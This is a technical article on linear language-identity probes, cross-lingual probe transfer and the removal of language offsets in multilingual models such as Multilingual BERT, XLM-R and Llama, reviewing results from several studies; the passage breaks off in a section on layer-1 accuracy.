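# Language-identity probes and cross-lingual probe transfer across the layers of transformer language models

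## Probes, layers and the meanings of "language-neutral"

A multilingual language model is a neural network that learns from text in many languages and can then process and produce them. The amount of training text often varies greatly between languages. English makes up 89.7% of the training text of Llama-2, a family of models from Meta, and Chinese makes up 0.13%, according to *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024). Llama-2 can still handle Chinese. One possible explanation is that, between input and output, the model turns a sentence into a form that depends little on its language, so what it learned from English text also applies to Chinese. Researchers call such a form language-neutral or language-agnostic.

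Two kinds of experiment provide evidence about whether that form exists. In the first, researchers train a simple classifier to identify the input's language from the model's internal activations. In the second, they train a classifier to identify some other property, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, using activations from one language, then test it on activations from another. Both experiments give a separate result for each layer of the network. Their results often seem to conflict with each other and with those of a third method, which converts activations into words. Much of this conflict is about what "language-neutral" means.

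### Hidden states

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary (32,000 entries in Llama-2). It looks up a vector for each token, 4,096 numbers long in the smallest Llama-2 model, and then a stack of layers, 32 in that model, updates the vectors one layer after another. The vector that the model holds for one token position after a given layer is a hidden state. Each layer adds something to the state already there:

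h_i^(j) = h_i^(j−1) + f_j(h_1^(j−1), …, h_i^(j−1))

Here i is the position, j is the layer, and f_j is the computation that layer j performs on the states at position i and all earlier positions. Before the first layer, a state depends only on its own token; afterwards, it can also carry information about earlier tokens. After the last layer, the model normalises the state and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix U, which has one row for each vocabulary token. This gives each token a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities for the next token.

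Many of the older experiments use Multilingual BERT, a Google model that covers 104 languages and has 12 layers, with states of 768 numbers (Libovický, Rosa and Fraser, *How Language-Neutral is Multilingual BERT?*, 2019). It fills in missing words instead of continuing a text, and each state can draw on words to its left and right.

### Linear probes

A linear probe is a linear classifier that a researcher trains on hidden states while the model itself stays frozen. For a hidden state h and a label y it computes

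p(y | h) = softmax(Wh + b)

where W has one row of weights for each possible label and b one constant for each. If the label is the language of the input, this is a language-identity probe. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, proposed the method for image classifiers and likened the probes to thermometers at many points in the network. They fitted a fresh W and b at every layer. Plotting the probe's accuracy against depth then gives a curve, and most of the evidence about language-neutral layers consists of such curves.

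A probe's accuracy can rise from layer to layer even when the layers add no information. In ResNet-50, an image network, the probe's error fell from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 after the last block, although no layer can add information about the picture that the layer before it lacked. The information became easier for a linear classifier to use. In a transformer, attention can also bring information to one token position from another. A rising curve for a single position therefore doesn't show, on its own, whether the information just arrived there or was already there in a form that a linear classifier could not use.

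Accuracy should also be compared with chance, which is 20% for five equally frequent languages, 50% for a balanced yes-or-no property, and higher than 50% if one of the two labels is more common. Kim and Lee (2025), in *How Language Directions Align with Token Geometry in Multilingual LLMs*, trained language-identity probes on 5,000 sentences in each of five languages and tested them on 2,500 more per language. On the vectors before the first layer, accuracy averaged 18 to 20% in each of their six models, which is about chance, but accuracy for single languages ranged from 0 to 57%. A probe that cannot tell languages apart still has to output a label, and it scores well on whichever label it outputs most, so only the average over languages is informative in this case.

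A probe that beats chance also does not show that training put the information there. Alain and Bengio probed an untrained network for recognising handwritten digits, and the error still fell from 8% to 2% across its random layers. Showing that training made the difference requires a second probe on a randomly initialised copy of the model, one of the baselines that Belinkov (2021) reviews in *Probing Classifiers*.

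The test sentences must be new to the probe, since a classifier with thousands of weights can memorise its training set. In cross-lingual experiments, even a new test sentence may be a translation of a training sentence, such as the French version of an English one, and a good score may then be partly due to their shared content.

Researchers must also choose which state represents a sentence. Kim and Lee used the state of the final token. In a left-to-right model, this is the only position with access to the whole sentence, but the model also produces the next word from it, so the state mixes information about the input with information about the upcoming output. The usual alternative is to average over all tokens. The choice can matter a good deal. In 2019, Libovický and colleagues matched sentences with their translations by distance alone and succeeded 64% of the time using the state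 of a special marker token at the start of the input, and 78% of the time using the average over the other tokens. Two studies that use different positions can therefore disagree about a layer without either being wrong.

### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe's accuracy on new sentences can depend more on what the probe has memorised than on what the model represents. If "walk" was a verb throughout the training data, a probe that recognises the word can output "verb" without any information about grammar. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, randomly assigned each distinct English word one of 45 part-of-speech tags and kept that tag wherever the word occurred. A probe can learn this control task only by recognising words and memorising their tags. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy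 on the control task.

They ran the check on ELMo, an English model that predates BERT. A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one nonlinear hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. This gap in selectivity between probes with nearly equal accuracy on real tags is much of the argument for linear probes, though the linear probe also learned many of the meaningless labels.

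Another result from the same paper is more worrying for comparisons between layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but clearly less selective (26.0 points against 31.4), so which layer seems to encode parts of speech better depends on the measure. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to extract from the first layer, which a plot of raw accuracy by layer cannot show.

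*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions an assumption behind selectivity, that the representation contributes nothing when a probe learns random labels. The paper's method scored 74.5% on a random-tag task and would have ranked as the least selective of the probes compared, but a separate test in the paper suggested the opposite. Language identity raises a more basic difficulty. Control tasks suit properties of words, and Belinkov finds it less clear how to extend them to properties of whole sentences. If each sentence gets a random label and none of the sentences recur in the test set, memorising the labels cannot help, and control accuracy stays at chance however powerful the probe is.

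*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), an English-language study of reasoning, uses a more promising design. Its probes predict which hidden states will succeed when a researcher transplants them into another run of the model. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so the probes might rely on position. One control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, and any margin the real probe has over this control must come from something other than position. The margin was positive for all 50 probes and averaged 0.284 AUROC for one model and 0.263 for the other. AUROC is the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, and 0.5 is chance. The same control would suit language-identity probes, for which script is an obvious shortcut. If the labels were shuffled among languages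 that share an alphabet, the margin would measure what the probe recovers beyond the alphabet.

None of these controls tests whether the model uses a property. A property is decodable if a specified kind of readout can recover it from the hidden state. It is causally used if changing it inside the model changes the model's behaviour in the predicted way. Belinkov describes experiments in which Elazar and colleagues removed properties such as part of speech from a model's states and found that performance did not always drop much, even when a probe had decoded the property accurately.

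### Lenses

A lens converts a hidden state into words. The blogger nostalgebraist proposed the first one, the logit lens, in *interpreting GPT* (2020). It treats an intermediate hidden state as though it were the final one and applies the last steps of the model to it at once:

p(next token | h) = softmax(U norm(h))

where norm is the model's own final normalisation. The tuned lens of Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, first passes the state through an affine map for that layer, softmax(U norm(Ah + b)), with A and b trained to bring the result as close as possible to the model's final output.

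These formulas look like the formula for a probe, but the matrix comes from a different source. A researcher fits a probe's W to labels, so the probe can use any direction in the hidden state that separates them, including directions that have no effect on the model's output. A lens keeps U, so it registers only what U would turn into token scores. An argument in nostalgebraist's post illustrates the difference. If a model rotated its vectors arbitrarily at each layer and undid the rotation later, no information would be lost, but the logit lens would return nonsense. A linear probe would be unaffected, because fitting W afresh at each layer accounts for the rotation. Real models mostly keep the same basis across layers because each layer adds to the previous state, which is presumably why the lens works as often as it does.

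The logit lens does not always work. Belrose and colleagues found that for BLOOM and OPT 125M, the token it ranked first was often the input token in more than half of the layers. Anyone who inferred a language from that output would find the input language and might mistake it for the language of the model's intermediate processing. The tuned lens predicts the final output more accurately, but this can be a drawback when studying which language a model uses internally. Wendler and colleagues avoided it because, if a model represents an answer in English midway and then produces it in Chinese, a map trained to reproduce the final output will tend to erase the English stage.

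### Three things called "the language"

Wendler and colleagues gave Llama-2 a short list of French words with their Chinese translations, ending with "fleur" and a blank. The model correctly produced "花". In the middle layers, at the position just before the answer, the logit lens ranked the English word "flower" first.

The language of that hidden state could be French, the language of the word to translate; Chinese, the language to be produced; or English, the language of the tokens that the lens favours. English is in this case a pivot language, one that intermediate states appear to favour although it is neither the input nor the output language. How widely this holds across models is a question for the lens experiments. The first two answers are facts about the task, while the third depends on the lens and on a rule for assigning tokens to languages. Such a rule is hard to define because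 some words, such as "an" in English and German, belong to more than one language. Wendler and colleagues had to restrict themselves to words whose tokens identified a single language.

In ordinary text, the input and output languages are usually the same, because a French sentence normally continues in French. A language-identity probe with near-perfect accuracy in a late layer may therefore be detecting the language of the input or the language the model is about to produce, and testing on more ordinary text cannot show which. Translation prompts can separate the two because their input and output languages differ.

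Geometry and lens methods can also assign different languages to the same state. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, point out that a state may lie nearest to the cluster of states from one language but decode as words of another. They treat the "latent language" as something researchers infer but never observe, and they concede that their comparison cannot show which method is right because there is no ground truth to check against.

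### Four tests of neutrality

Definitions of neutrality tend to bundle several claims. *Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors* (2026) calls representations language-agnostic if they encode content independently of language identity, so that similar concepts from different languages lie close together. But closeness does not require independence. Taken separately, the claims in the literature amount to four tests:

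1. No classifier of a stated kind can recover the language from the hidden state.
2. A probe for some other property, trained in one language, works in another. This is probe transfer.
3. Translations lie closer together than unrelated sentences.
4. A state from one language can replace the matching state from another without changing the model's behaviour.

The first meaning is the strictest. Libovický, Rosa and Fraser (2020) argue in *On the Language Neutrality of Pre-trained Multilingual Representations* that if a representation captures everything in a language-neutral way, it should be hard to tell which language a sentence is in. However, a linear probe needs only one usable direction among thousands, so a layer can fail this test because of a tiny, consistent difference that affects nothing else. Passing is not conclusive either, because a nonlinear classifier might succeed where the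 linear one failed.

Transfer is the most common test of language neutrality, but Libovický and colleagues distrust it. Researchers usually stop training when accuracy on the training language stops improving. By then the probe may have over-adapted to that language, so a poor result may reflect how the probe was trained. Good results can also mislead. A system that learns a task from several languages at once may first identify the language and then apply a rule specific to it. A linear probe trained only on English cannot do this, so its success in French is better evidence of something shared between the languages, although that could be as trivial as sentence length or punctuation.

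The third test requires no training. Libovický and colleagues took 3,000 sentences with their translations and checked, for each sentence, whether its own translation was the nearest of the 3,000 candidates in the other language. Because all the candidates are in the other language, the test for an English sentence compares its French translation with unrelated French sentences but never with unrelated English ones. A layer can therefore pass even if every English sentence is closer to every other English sentence than to any French one. A stricter version would include both languages among the candidates.

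The fourth test is the only one that involves the model's behaviour. It uses activation patching, in which researchers insert a hidden state from one run into another and observe the output. *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) cites patching experiments in which researchers changed the language of the output and its content independently. A layer can pass this test simply because no later computation uses the state at that position, so replacing it changes nothing, whatever it contains. The experiment therefore needs a control in which the replacement comes from an unrelated sentence and the output does change.

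One layer can pass some tests and fail others. If switching language shifts every state by roughly the same vector, the language is easy to decode, but a probe along some other direction is unaffected and still transfers. Transfer can succeed where the distance test fails, because a probe uses a few directions and a distance sums over all of them. In the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, Belrose and colleagues found two outlier dimensions that dominated the variation among hidden states from the fourth layer on. The reverse happens when translations are close overall but the probed property, such as grammatical gender, takes a different form in each language. Any of the first three results can also differ from the fourth, since the model may never use the information that a probe decodes.

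The common expectation that outer layers are language-specific and middle layers language-agnostic is therefore four different expectations. *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (2026) traces it through many earlier studies, which used different methods. That paper's full title ends with "Everywhere", so the expectation is also in dispute.

### Measuring transfer

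Two numbers describe how well a probe transfers. The transfer gap is the within-language accuracy minus the cross-language accuracy. The normalised transfer score takes chance into account:

(cross-language accuracy − chance) / (within-language accuracy − chance)

Suppose a probe for a balanced yes-or-no property reaches 0.95 accuracy on new sentences in English, its training language, and 0.85 on French. The gap is 0.10. The score is (0.85 − 0.50) / (0.95 − 0.50) = 0.35 / 0.45, or 0.78, so the probe's margin above chance in French is about four fifths of its margin in English. With ten equally frequent labels, chance would be 0.10, and the same two accuracies would give a score of 0.88.

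A small gap can make a bad probe look as if it transfers well. A probe with an accuracy of 0.55 in English and 0.54 in French has a gap of only 0.01, but its English accuracy is so close to chance that there was almost nothing to transfer. The score of 0.80 is also unreliable here, because with 1,000 test sentences, sampling error can move the French accuracy by 0.03 in either direction, which puts the score anywhere between about 0.2 and 1.4. The score is informative only at layers where the within-language accuracy is well above chance.

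"Within-language" can also mean two things: testing the English probe on new English sentences, as above, or training and testing a second probe in French. If the property is harder to decode in French, that difficulty counts as a failure of transfer only under the first meaning.

Finally, accuracy depends on a threshold. Suppose the shift from English to French pushes all French states in the probe's "yes" direction. The probe may then output "yes" for every French sentence and score 0.50, while AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores, stays as high as in English. If a probe has low accuracy but high AUROC in the new language, the two languages share the probe's direction, but its threshold is wrong for the new language.

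## Multilingual BERT: language identity as an offset between languages

Much of the debate about language-neutral layers goes back to studies of Multilingual BERT. In 2019, Libovický and colleagues proposed that the model's vector for a sentence is the sum of a language component, which is similar for every sentence in that language, and a meaning component, which works the same way in all languages. Translating any sentence from one language to another would then shift its vector by roughly the same language offset, which is the difference between the two languages' mean vectors. The proposal built on work by Pires and colleagues, who had found that subtracting the average difference between two languages made sentences easier to match with their translations.

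Libovický and colleagues tested the proposal with language-identity probes and tried several ways of removing the language component. In 2020, they published an extended version with some very different numbers.

### Identifying the language

The probe's dataset had 110,000 Wikipedia sentences in each language, of which 5,000 were set aside for validation and 5,000 for the final test. The 2020 version covers 73 languages, so chance accuracy is about 1.4%. A linear probe reached 96.0% accuracy on the average of a sentence's token vectors and 93.5% on the vector of the marker token at the start of the input. FastText, a dedicated language identifier, reached 91.8% after training on the same sentences.

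These scores are from the layer where the language was easiest to identify, which was layer 5 of 12 for the average and layer 12 for the marker token. Averaged vectors matched sentences with their translations best at layer 8, four layers before the marker token's best layer for identifying the language.

Libovický and colleagues suspected that the cause was one of multilingual BERT's training tasks, judging whether one sentence follows another in a text, because knowing the language helps with that. But XLM-R, a later multilingual model trained without this task, still reached 95.0% accuracy, so the task is unlikely to be the main cause.

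### Adversarial training, centring and projection

The most elaborate attempt to remove language identity was adversarial training. Libovický and colleagues continued training multilingual BERT to fill in missing words while training classifiers at every layer to identify the language. They reversed the sign of the error signal passed from the classifiers to the model, so each update made the language harder to identify instead of helping the classifiers.

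Centring, a much simpler method, subtracts each language's mean state from the states of all sentences in that language. It requires no translations, but the language of each sentence must be known.

The projection does require translations. For each language, Libovický and colleagues fitted a linear map from a sentence's vector to the vector of its English translation. Each map is a matrix of about 590,000 numbers, fitted on 500 to 3,000 sentence pairs.

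They measured the effects on language identification, sentence retrieval and word alignment. Retrieval is the nearest-translation test with 3,000 candidates, averaged over 30 language pairs. In word alignment, an algorithm links the words of a sentence to the words of its translation to minimize the total cosine distance. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, measures how closely these links match links made by hand. The table gives the 2020 results for Multilingual BERT.

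| Treatment | Identification, average | Identification, marker token | Retrieval, average | Retrieval, marker token | Alignment F1, English–German |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.0% | 93.5% | 77.6% | 63.9% | 0.767 |
| Adversarial training | 95.1% | 79.6% | 75.5% | 54.9% | 0.768 |
| Centring | 85.3% | 86.7% | 83.8% | 68.4% | not tested |
| Projection | not reported | not reported | 98.3% | 91.5% | about 0.005 higher |

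Adversarial training made the language harder to identify from the marker token but had almost no effect on identification from the averaged vectors. It also made retrieval slightly worse, so the information it removed was not what separated translations from each other. Centring improved retrieval even though the language was still easy to identify. The projection made retrieval from averaged vectors nearly perfect, but there are no identification scores to show whether the projected vectors still reveal the language.

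In the 2019 paper, language identification from the average fell to 28.5% after centring and to 23.0% after adversarial training, whereas the 2020 version reports 85.3% and 95.1%. The marker-token scores are the same in both. The 2020 version concludes that adversarial training did not help, but it does not discuss the changed numbers. It also still describes centring as removing language information "to a great extent", which fits the older number much better. Anyone citing the 2019 paper as evidence that centring nearly erases language identity is relying on a figure that the 2020 version replaced.

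The alignment scores are good even without any treatment. Multilingual BERT beat FastAlign, a statistical aligner trained with a million additional sentence pairs, on all five language pairs, and a stronger aligner, Efmaral, on three. FastAlign scored 0.741 on English–German. Libovický and colleagues did not test centring here because they argued that it would change all distances equally and leave the best alignment unchanged. This isn't true of cosine distance in general, because it depends on the angle between two vectors as seen from the origin, and centring moves the origin separately for each language. The effect of centring on alignment is therefore unknown, though the tiny gain from projection suggests that it would be small.

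These treatments were less effective on a harder task. Libovický and colleagues used the distance between an English sentence and its machine translation into German to predict how much a human translator would have to correct. Before treatment, the distance did not correlate with the number of corrections. The correlation was 0.005 after centring and 0.163 after projection, compared with 0.419 for a network they trained on the task. A close match in overall topic is enough to find the right translation among 3,000 sentences, but it does not indicate whether a translation contains errors.

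### What an offset does to a probe

The proposal can be written as

h = m(L) + c(x)

where m(L) is the mean state of language L and c(x) is the content of sentence x, which averages to zero within each language. Take a probe for some yes-or-no property, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, with weights w and constant b. It answers "yes" when w·h + b is above zero. A researcher trains it in language S and tests it in language T. For a sentence in S, the score is

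w·c(x) + w·m(S) + b

and for its translation in T, the score is

w·c(x) + w·m(T) + b.

The two scores differ by w·(m(T) − m(S)), which doesn't depend on x, so the scores of all sentences in T shift by the same amount. Their order and the AUROC stay the same, but accuracy can fall a lot because the threshold doesn't shift with the scores. The language may also be perfectly decodable, because a different probe, with weights along m(T) − m(S), can separate S from T whenever the offset is large compared with the spread of the content in that direction.

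In a two-dimensional example, the English mean is (0, 0) and the French mean is (4, 0). The content is +1 on the second axis for "yes" sentences and −1 for "no" sentences. Both probes below have b = 0.

| Sentence | State | Score with w = (0, 1) | Score with w = (0.5, 1) | Score with w = (0.5, 1) after centring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, yes | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| English, no | (0, −1) | −1 | −1 | −1 |
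| French, yes | (4, 1) | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| French, no | (4, −1) | −1 | 1 | −1 |

Checking whether the first number is above 2 identifies the language. The probe (0, 1) still transfers perfectly because it gives that number zero weight. The probe (0.5, 1) is just as good in English, but it gives the French sentences scores of 3 and 1. Both are above zero, so it classifies every French sentence as "yes" and its accuracy on a balanced test is 50%. Its AUROC is 1.0 because every true "yes" sentence still scores higher than every true "no" sentence. Centring changes the French scores to 1 and −1 and brings the accuracy back to 100%.

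English data alone cannot show which of these probes is better. The first number is 0 in every English state, so the first weight has no effect on any English score, and training leaves it at its starting value, such as 0.5. A penalty on large weights would push it to zero and produce the probe that transfers, but this would result from the penalty, not from the English sentences.

In a real model, English states vary at least a little in almost every direction, so the data determine the weights, but a milder form of the problem remains. If English sentences barely vary along the offset, a small accidental correlation with the property can give that direction a large weight. This does little harm in English, but French sentences lie far outside the range on which the probe learned that weight. So two researchers who use different penalties can get different transfer accuracy from the same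 hidden states.

The AUROC result holds only when the test set contains a single language. If the test set combines the English and French sentences in the example, the French "no" sentence ties with the English "yes" sentence at a score of 1, and the AUROC of the probe (0.5, 1) drops to 0.875.

Centring can also fail, because it assumes that the average content is the same in both languages. Suppose 90% of the French sample are "yes" sentences. The French mean is then (4, 0.8), and after centring even the good probe (0, 1) gives scores of 0.2 for "yes" and −1.8 for "no". A little noise would make it misclassify many "yes" sentences as "no". Differences in topic between two corpora can cause the same problem.

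### Where the offset model fails

Centring gave a retrieval accuracy of 83.8%. If the offset model were exact, centring would make every sentence's vector identical to that of its translation, and retrieval would be perfect. The projection, which can also rotate and stretch the vectors, reached 98.3%, so much of the difference between languages that remained after centring was linear.

Multilingual BERT's identification accuracy of 85.3% after centring is not a good measure of how much language information lies outside the offset. Suppose centring makes all the language means exactly equal and the probe has the same number of training sentences in each language. When the probe's weights are zero, the gradient of the usual training loss depends only on the differences between the means, so it is also zero. Because the loss is convex, this is the minimum, and a fully trained probe gives every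 language the same probability. This happened with older word embeddings that give each word one fixed vector. Identification fell from 99.5% to 2.3% after centring, which is chance for the 44 languages in that test. For multilingual BERT, either the subtraction left small differences between the means, which a probe can amplify, or the probe stopped short of the minimum, but the 2020 paper doesn't report which.

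Chang, Tu and Bergen (2022), in *The Geometry of Multilingual Language Model Representations*, tested the idea more directly on XLM-R, with 88 languages. For each language, they found the directions in which its token states vary most, a median of 335 out of 768. They then ran the model on text in that language while discarding all variation in other directions, and measured how much worse it predicted the text.

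Keeping only the language's own directions did little damage, while using the mean and directions of another language did a great deal. Using the other language's directions with the original mean did only moderate damage in the middle layers. Most, but not all, of the difference between languages therefore lay in the means. In layers 6 to 11, the average distance between two languages after centring was equivalent to a rotation of less than five degrees.

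A second experiment changed the language of the model's predictions. Normally, 75% of the tokens XLM-R predicted were in the input language's vocabulary and 10% were in that of any given other language, mainly because vocabularies overlap. Adding the offset towards a target language made the model predict more of that language's tokens. Chang and colleagues strengthened the effect by also removing variation in directions where the target language's representations hardly vary. Together, the two changes raised the target language's share to 47% and cut the input language's share to 21%. If languages differed only by an offset, adding it would already have produced a normal state in the target language, and the second step could not have helped.

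They attribute this to some directions varying a lot in one language and very little in another. An offset shifts this variation without removing it, so it acts as noise in the target language.

Chang and colleagues also found directions that fit the offset model well and match the geometry of the two-dimensional example. Along some "language-sensitive" axes, states clustered by language family, and these axes hardly changed between layers 5 and 9. Along "language-neutral" axes, nouns, verbs and adjectives separated in the same way across languages. However, they found the part-of-speech axes using data from many languages at once and judged the result from plots, which is weaker evidence than a probe trained on one language that works in another. They also warn that two languages can have the same spread along an axis even though the axis encodes different features in each. Their evidence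 comes from one model, and 52 of the 88 languages are Indo-European.

These departures matter for probes because centring cannot correct them. Suppose the French axis for the property in the example is at an angle θ to the English one. After centring, the probe (0, 1) gives French scores of cos θ and −cos θ. At five degrees the scores are 0.996 and −0.996, a negligible loss. At 90 degrees both are zero, and beyond that the probe ranks the French sentences in reverse. The five degrees in XLM-R describe whole sets of directions, and the angle for a single property could be far larger. A pure offset cannot explain a fall in AUROC in the new language, because it shifts every score in that language by the same amount.

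### Removing language identity for retrieval

Most recent work on removing language identity aims to improve multilingual search. A search system turns queries and documents into vectors, called embeddings, and returns the documents closest to the query. If the collection contains several languages, an offset between them can put the wrong documents first. In the two-dimensional example, the English sentence (0, 1) is 4 units from its French translation but only 2 from the English sentence with the opposite content.

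Current models have this problem too. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Steering beyond Language*, used Llama-2 to embed sentences in 18 languages. In 36.2% of their comparisons, an unrelated sentence in the same language was closer to the original than a translation was. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *LANGSAE EDITING*, used the embedding model multilingual-e5-large to search a collection with equal numbers of documents in ten languages. For Chinese queries, 97.7% of the irrelevant documents in the top 20 were also in Chinese.

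The most direct remedy is to subtract the offset, though how much this helps depends on the model. Jang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT*, estimated one offset vector per language from 533,000 English passages and their machine translations, then subtracted the matching vector from every non-English document. They scored the results with nDCG@20, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant documents are nearer the top of the first 20. With English queries, the average score over four benchmarks rose from 0.633 to 0.737 for multilingual-e5-large, but only from 0.715 to 0.717 for bge-m3.

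An alternative to centring is to remove entire directions, which also removes any variation within a language along them. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Low-rank Subspaces for Language-agnostic Multilingual Representations*, removed the directions along which the language means differ and compared this with centring. When a version of Multilingual BERT searched a mixed-language collection for answers, centring raised mean average precision, another ranking score, from 23.4% to 44.7%, and removing the directions raised it slightly more, to 45.9%. When the task was to find a translation among candidates in a single language, centring raised accuracy from 37.5% to 39.6%, while removing the directions raised it to 44.6%. The small gain from centring in the second task is to be expected, because candidates in one language all share the same offset, so it gives none of them an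 advantage. The larger gain from removing directions suggests that variation within each language was also reducing accuracy, as Chang and colleagues had found in XLM-R.

Lin and colleagues took a similar approach inside Llama-2, at every layer from 17 to the last. They compared each sentence with the average of its translations into 15 languages and removed the 14 directions that best captured the differences, 14 being the most dimensions in which 15 language means can differ. With a basic method of extracting embeddings, the score for finding translations rose from 44.3 to 97.1 on the BUCC benchmark and from 13.0 to 47.9 on Tatoeba. The average score on tasks within a single language also rose, from 43.8 to 51.1. Those tasks don't involve documents in other languages, so the intervention must have done more than stop languages from competing with each other.

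Such methods may also remove something that all languages share. *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings* (2025) reports that, for the instruction-tuned version of multilingual-e5-large, the mean embedding had a length of 0.850 for English sentences and 0.843 for sentences from ten languages together. If the language means pointed in very different directions, they would partly cancel and the joint mean would be much shorter. Centring each language therefore removes a large common component along with the offset, and removing that component can by itself change cosine similarities.

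As a control, Kim and colleagues removed the dominant directions from multilingual-e5-large embeddings without regard to language, and nDCG@20 on their main benchmark rose only from 0.536 to 0.539. Their own method raised it to 0.653. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that here rewrites each embedding as a combination of at most 4,096 active units out of 262,144. They switched off units that were active in at least 99.9% of the texts in a language and converted the result back into an embedding.

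Switching off only the units that were this frequent in a single language lowered the score to 0.518. The score improved only when they also switched off units that were frequent in several languages, which they think may reflect shared scripts or ways of splitting words into tokens. This does not fit well with the idea that each language has a separate identity component. When they lowered the cutoff from 99.9% to 99.5%, the score fell to 0.087 because the method was now removing content as well.

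The benefits are smallest in models whose training already brought languages together. Kim and colleagues' method raised the score of jina-embeddings-v3 only from 0.540 to 0.543. Xie and colleagues found almost no change in LaBSE, which learned from translation pairs and already retrieved 95.5% of translations. According to *Static Word Embeddings for Sentence Semantic Representation* (2025), the embedding model mGTE separated English from Japanese at every layer before fine-tuning, but afterwards it separated languages only in its lower layers. *Disentangled Contrastive Learning for Zero-Shot Multilingual Dense Retrieval* (2026) describes a similar change in XLM-R after it was trained to separate meaning from language. Both papers assess language separation using two-dimensional plots, which can hide differences that a linear probe would find.

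Removing language identity from embeddings can also do harm. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple and Effective Method To Eliminate the Self Language Bias*, removed the strongest direction in each language's embeddings. This nearly doubled mean average precision, from 23.3 to 45.2, in a model strongly biased toward answers in the language of the question. In a model trained on questions and answers in different languages, the score fell from 62.6 to 59.5, because language no longer dominates the embeddings and the strongest directions carry content instead.

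In the same paper, Yang and colleagues tested probe transfer. They trained a linear classifier on Multilingual BERT's states for English product reviews to tell positive reviews from negative, then tested it in German, French and Japanese. Removing two directions per language raised average accuracy in those three languages from 71.7% to 73.2%, and English accuracy from 80.0% to 80.5%. The gap between English and the other languages shrank only from 8.3 points to 7.3. If the removal eliminated most of the offset, as the retrieval results suggest, the offset caused only a small part of the transfer gap.

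## Six large language models: identifying the input language at every layer

Most newer models are much larger than Multilingual BERT and generate text from left to right. Kim and Lee measured how well a linear probe identifies the input language at each layer of six such models.

The models come from three families. Llama-3.1-8B is a Meta model, and OpenMath2-8B is a version of it trained further in mathematics. Qwen2.5-7B is an Alibaba model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B is its mathematical counterpart, and OpenR1-7B is a reasoning model built on Qwen. GPT-OSS-20B is an OpenAI model with public weights. Models in the same family share a vocabulary and much of their training, so the six results are not all independent.

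The sentences are in English, Spanish, French, German and Chinese. They come from XNLI, a benchmark in which every language has translations of the same English originals, so a probe cannot infer the language from a sentence's topic. At each layer, Kim and Lee trained a linear probe and a small nonlinear one on the final token's state. They normalised the states first, because vector length varies between layers and could affect training. They report 2,680 training runs, or five for each kind of probe at each of 268 layers. The published configurations of the six models add up to 172 layers, and Kim and Lee don't explain the difference.

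### Accuracy by layer

The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the five languages except in the last column. Layer 0 is the state before the first layer.

| Model | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Last layer | All layers, linear | All layers, nonlinear | Chinese only, all layers, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.0 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 96.2 | 96.0 | 96.0 |
| OpenMath2-8B | 20.0 | 99.7 | 97.8 | 95.5 | 95.6 | 92.9 |
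| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.9 | 98.6 | 98.8 | 95.2 | 94.8 | 94.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 17.8 | 95.0 | 96.6 | 92.9 | 93.0 | 80.8 |
| OpenR1-7B | 18.5 | 92.8 | 97.2 | 94.0 | 93.9 | 83.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 19.9 | 93.4 | 88.4 | 85.5 | 89.9 | 71.6 |

Probe accuracy rises from about chance to at least 92.8% at layer 1 in every model, and it is still high at the last layer in most of them. There is no sign that the input language becomes unidentifiable in the middle layers.

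The paper's introduction gives an average accuracy of 99.8% for linear probes, but the averages in its table run from 85.5% to 96.2%. The paper doesn't specify whether these averages include the low scores at layer 0. If they do, leaving that layer out would raise the average to about 98.6% for Llama-3.1-8B and 88.3% for GPT-OSS-20B, so no model would reach 99.8%. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy is 99.8% at layer 1 and at the last layer. The paper also claims that accuracy exceeds 90% at every layer after layer 0 in all models, but GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy isn't above 90% at its last layer.

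*Language Directions in Multilingual LLMs* (Kim and Lee, 2026), a revised version for a student workshop at the ACL conference, makes more modest claims. Its abstract reports a jump of 73.5 to 80.7 points at layer 1, which matches the table, and omits the 99.8% figure.

Chinese is the main exception to the high scores. In GPT-OSS-20B, the linear probe recognised 96.9% of Chinese sentences at layer 1 but only 59.2% at the last layer. In OpenR1-7B, the rate rose from 65.0% at layer 1 to 88.7% at the last. Chinese has the lowest average score, or ties for it, in five of the six models, although it is the only one of the five languages with its own script. The paper doesn't report which languages the probes confused with Chinese, so the cause is unclear.

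In five of the models, the nonlinear probe was hardly better than the linear one, with averages at most half a point apart. In GPT-OSS-20B it was 4.5 points better overall and 8.5 points better on Chinese. A linear probe therefore misses some of the language information in that model, at least with the training that Kim and Lee used. Almost all of the preprint's average gap of 0.58 points comes from this one model.

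### The jump at layer 1

Kim and Lee interpret the jump as an "early structural reorganization" in which the first layer separates the languages, and they suggest that this is inherent in the architecture. A simpler explanation is that the first layer may only need to copy information already present at other positions to the final token, whose state at layer 0 has no access to the rest of the sentence.

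Even so, accuracy at layer 0 is suspiciously low. A Chinese sentence normally ends in a Chinese character or the Chinese full stop "。", and sentences in the other four languages end in neither, so a probe on the last token should recognise Chinese easily. But its accuracy on Chinese was 20% in Llama-3.1-8B and 2.4% in all three Qwen models.

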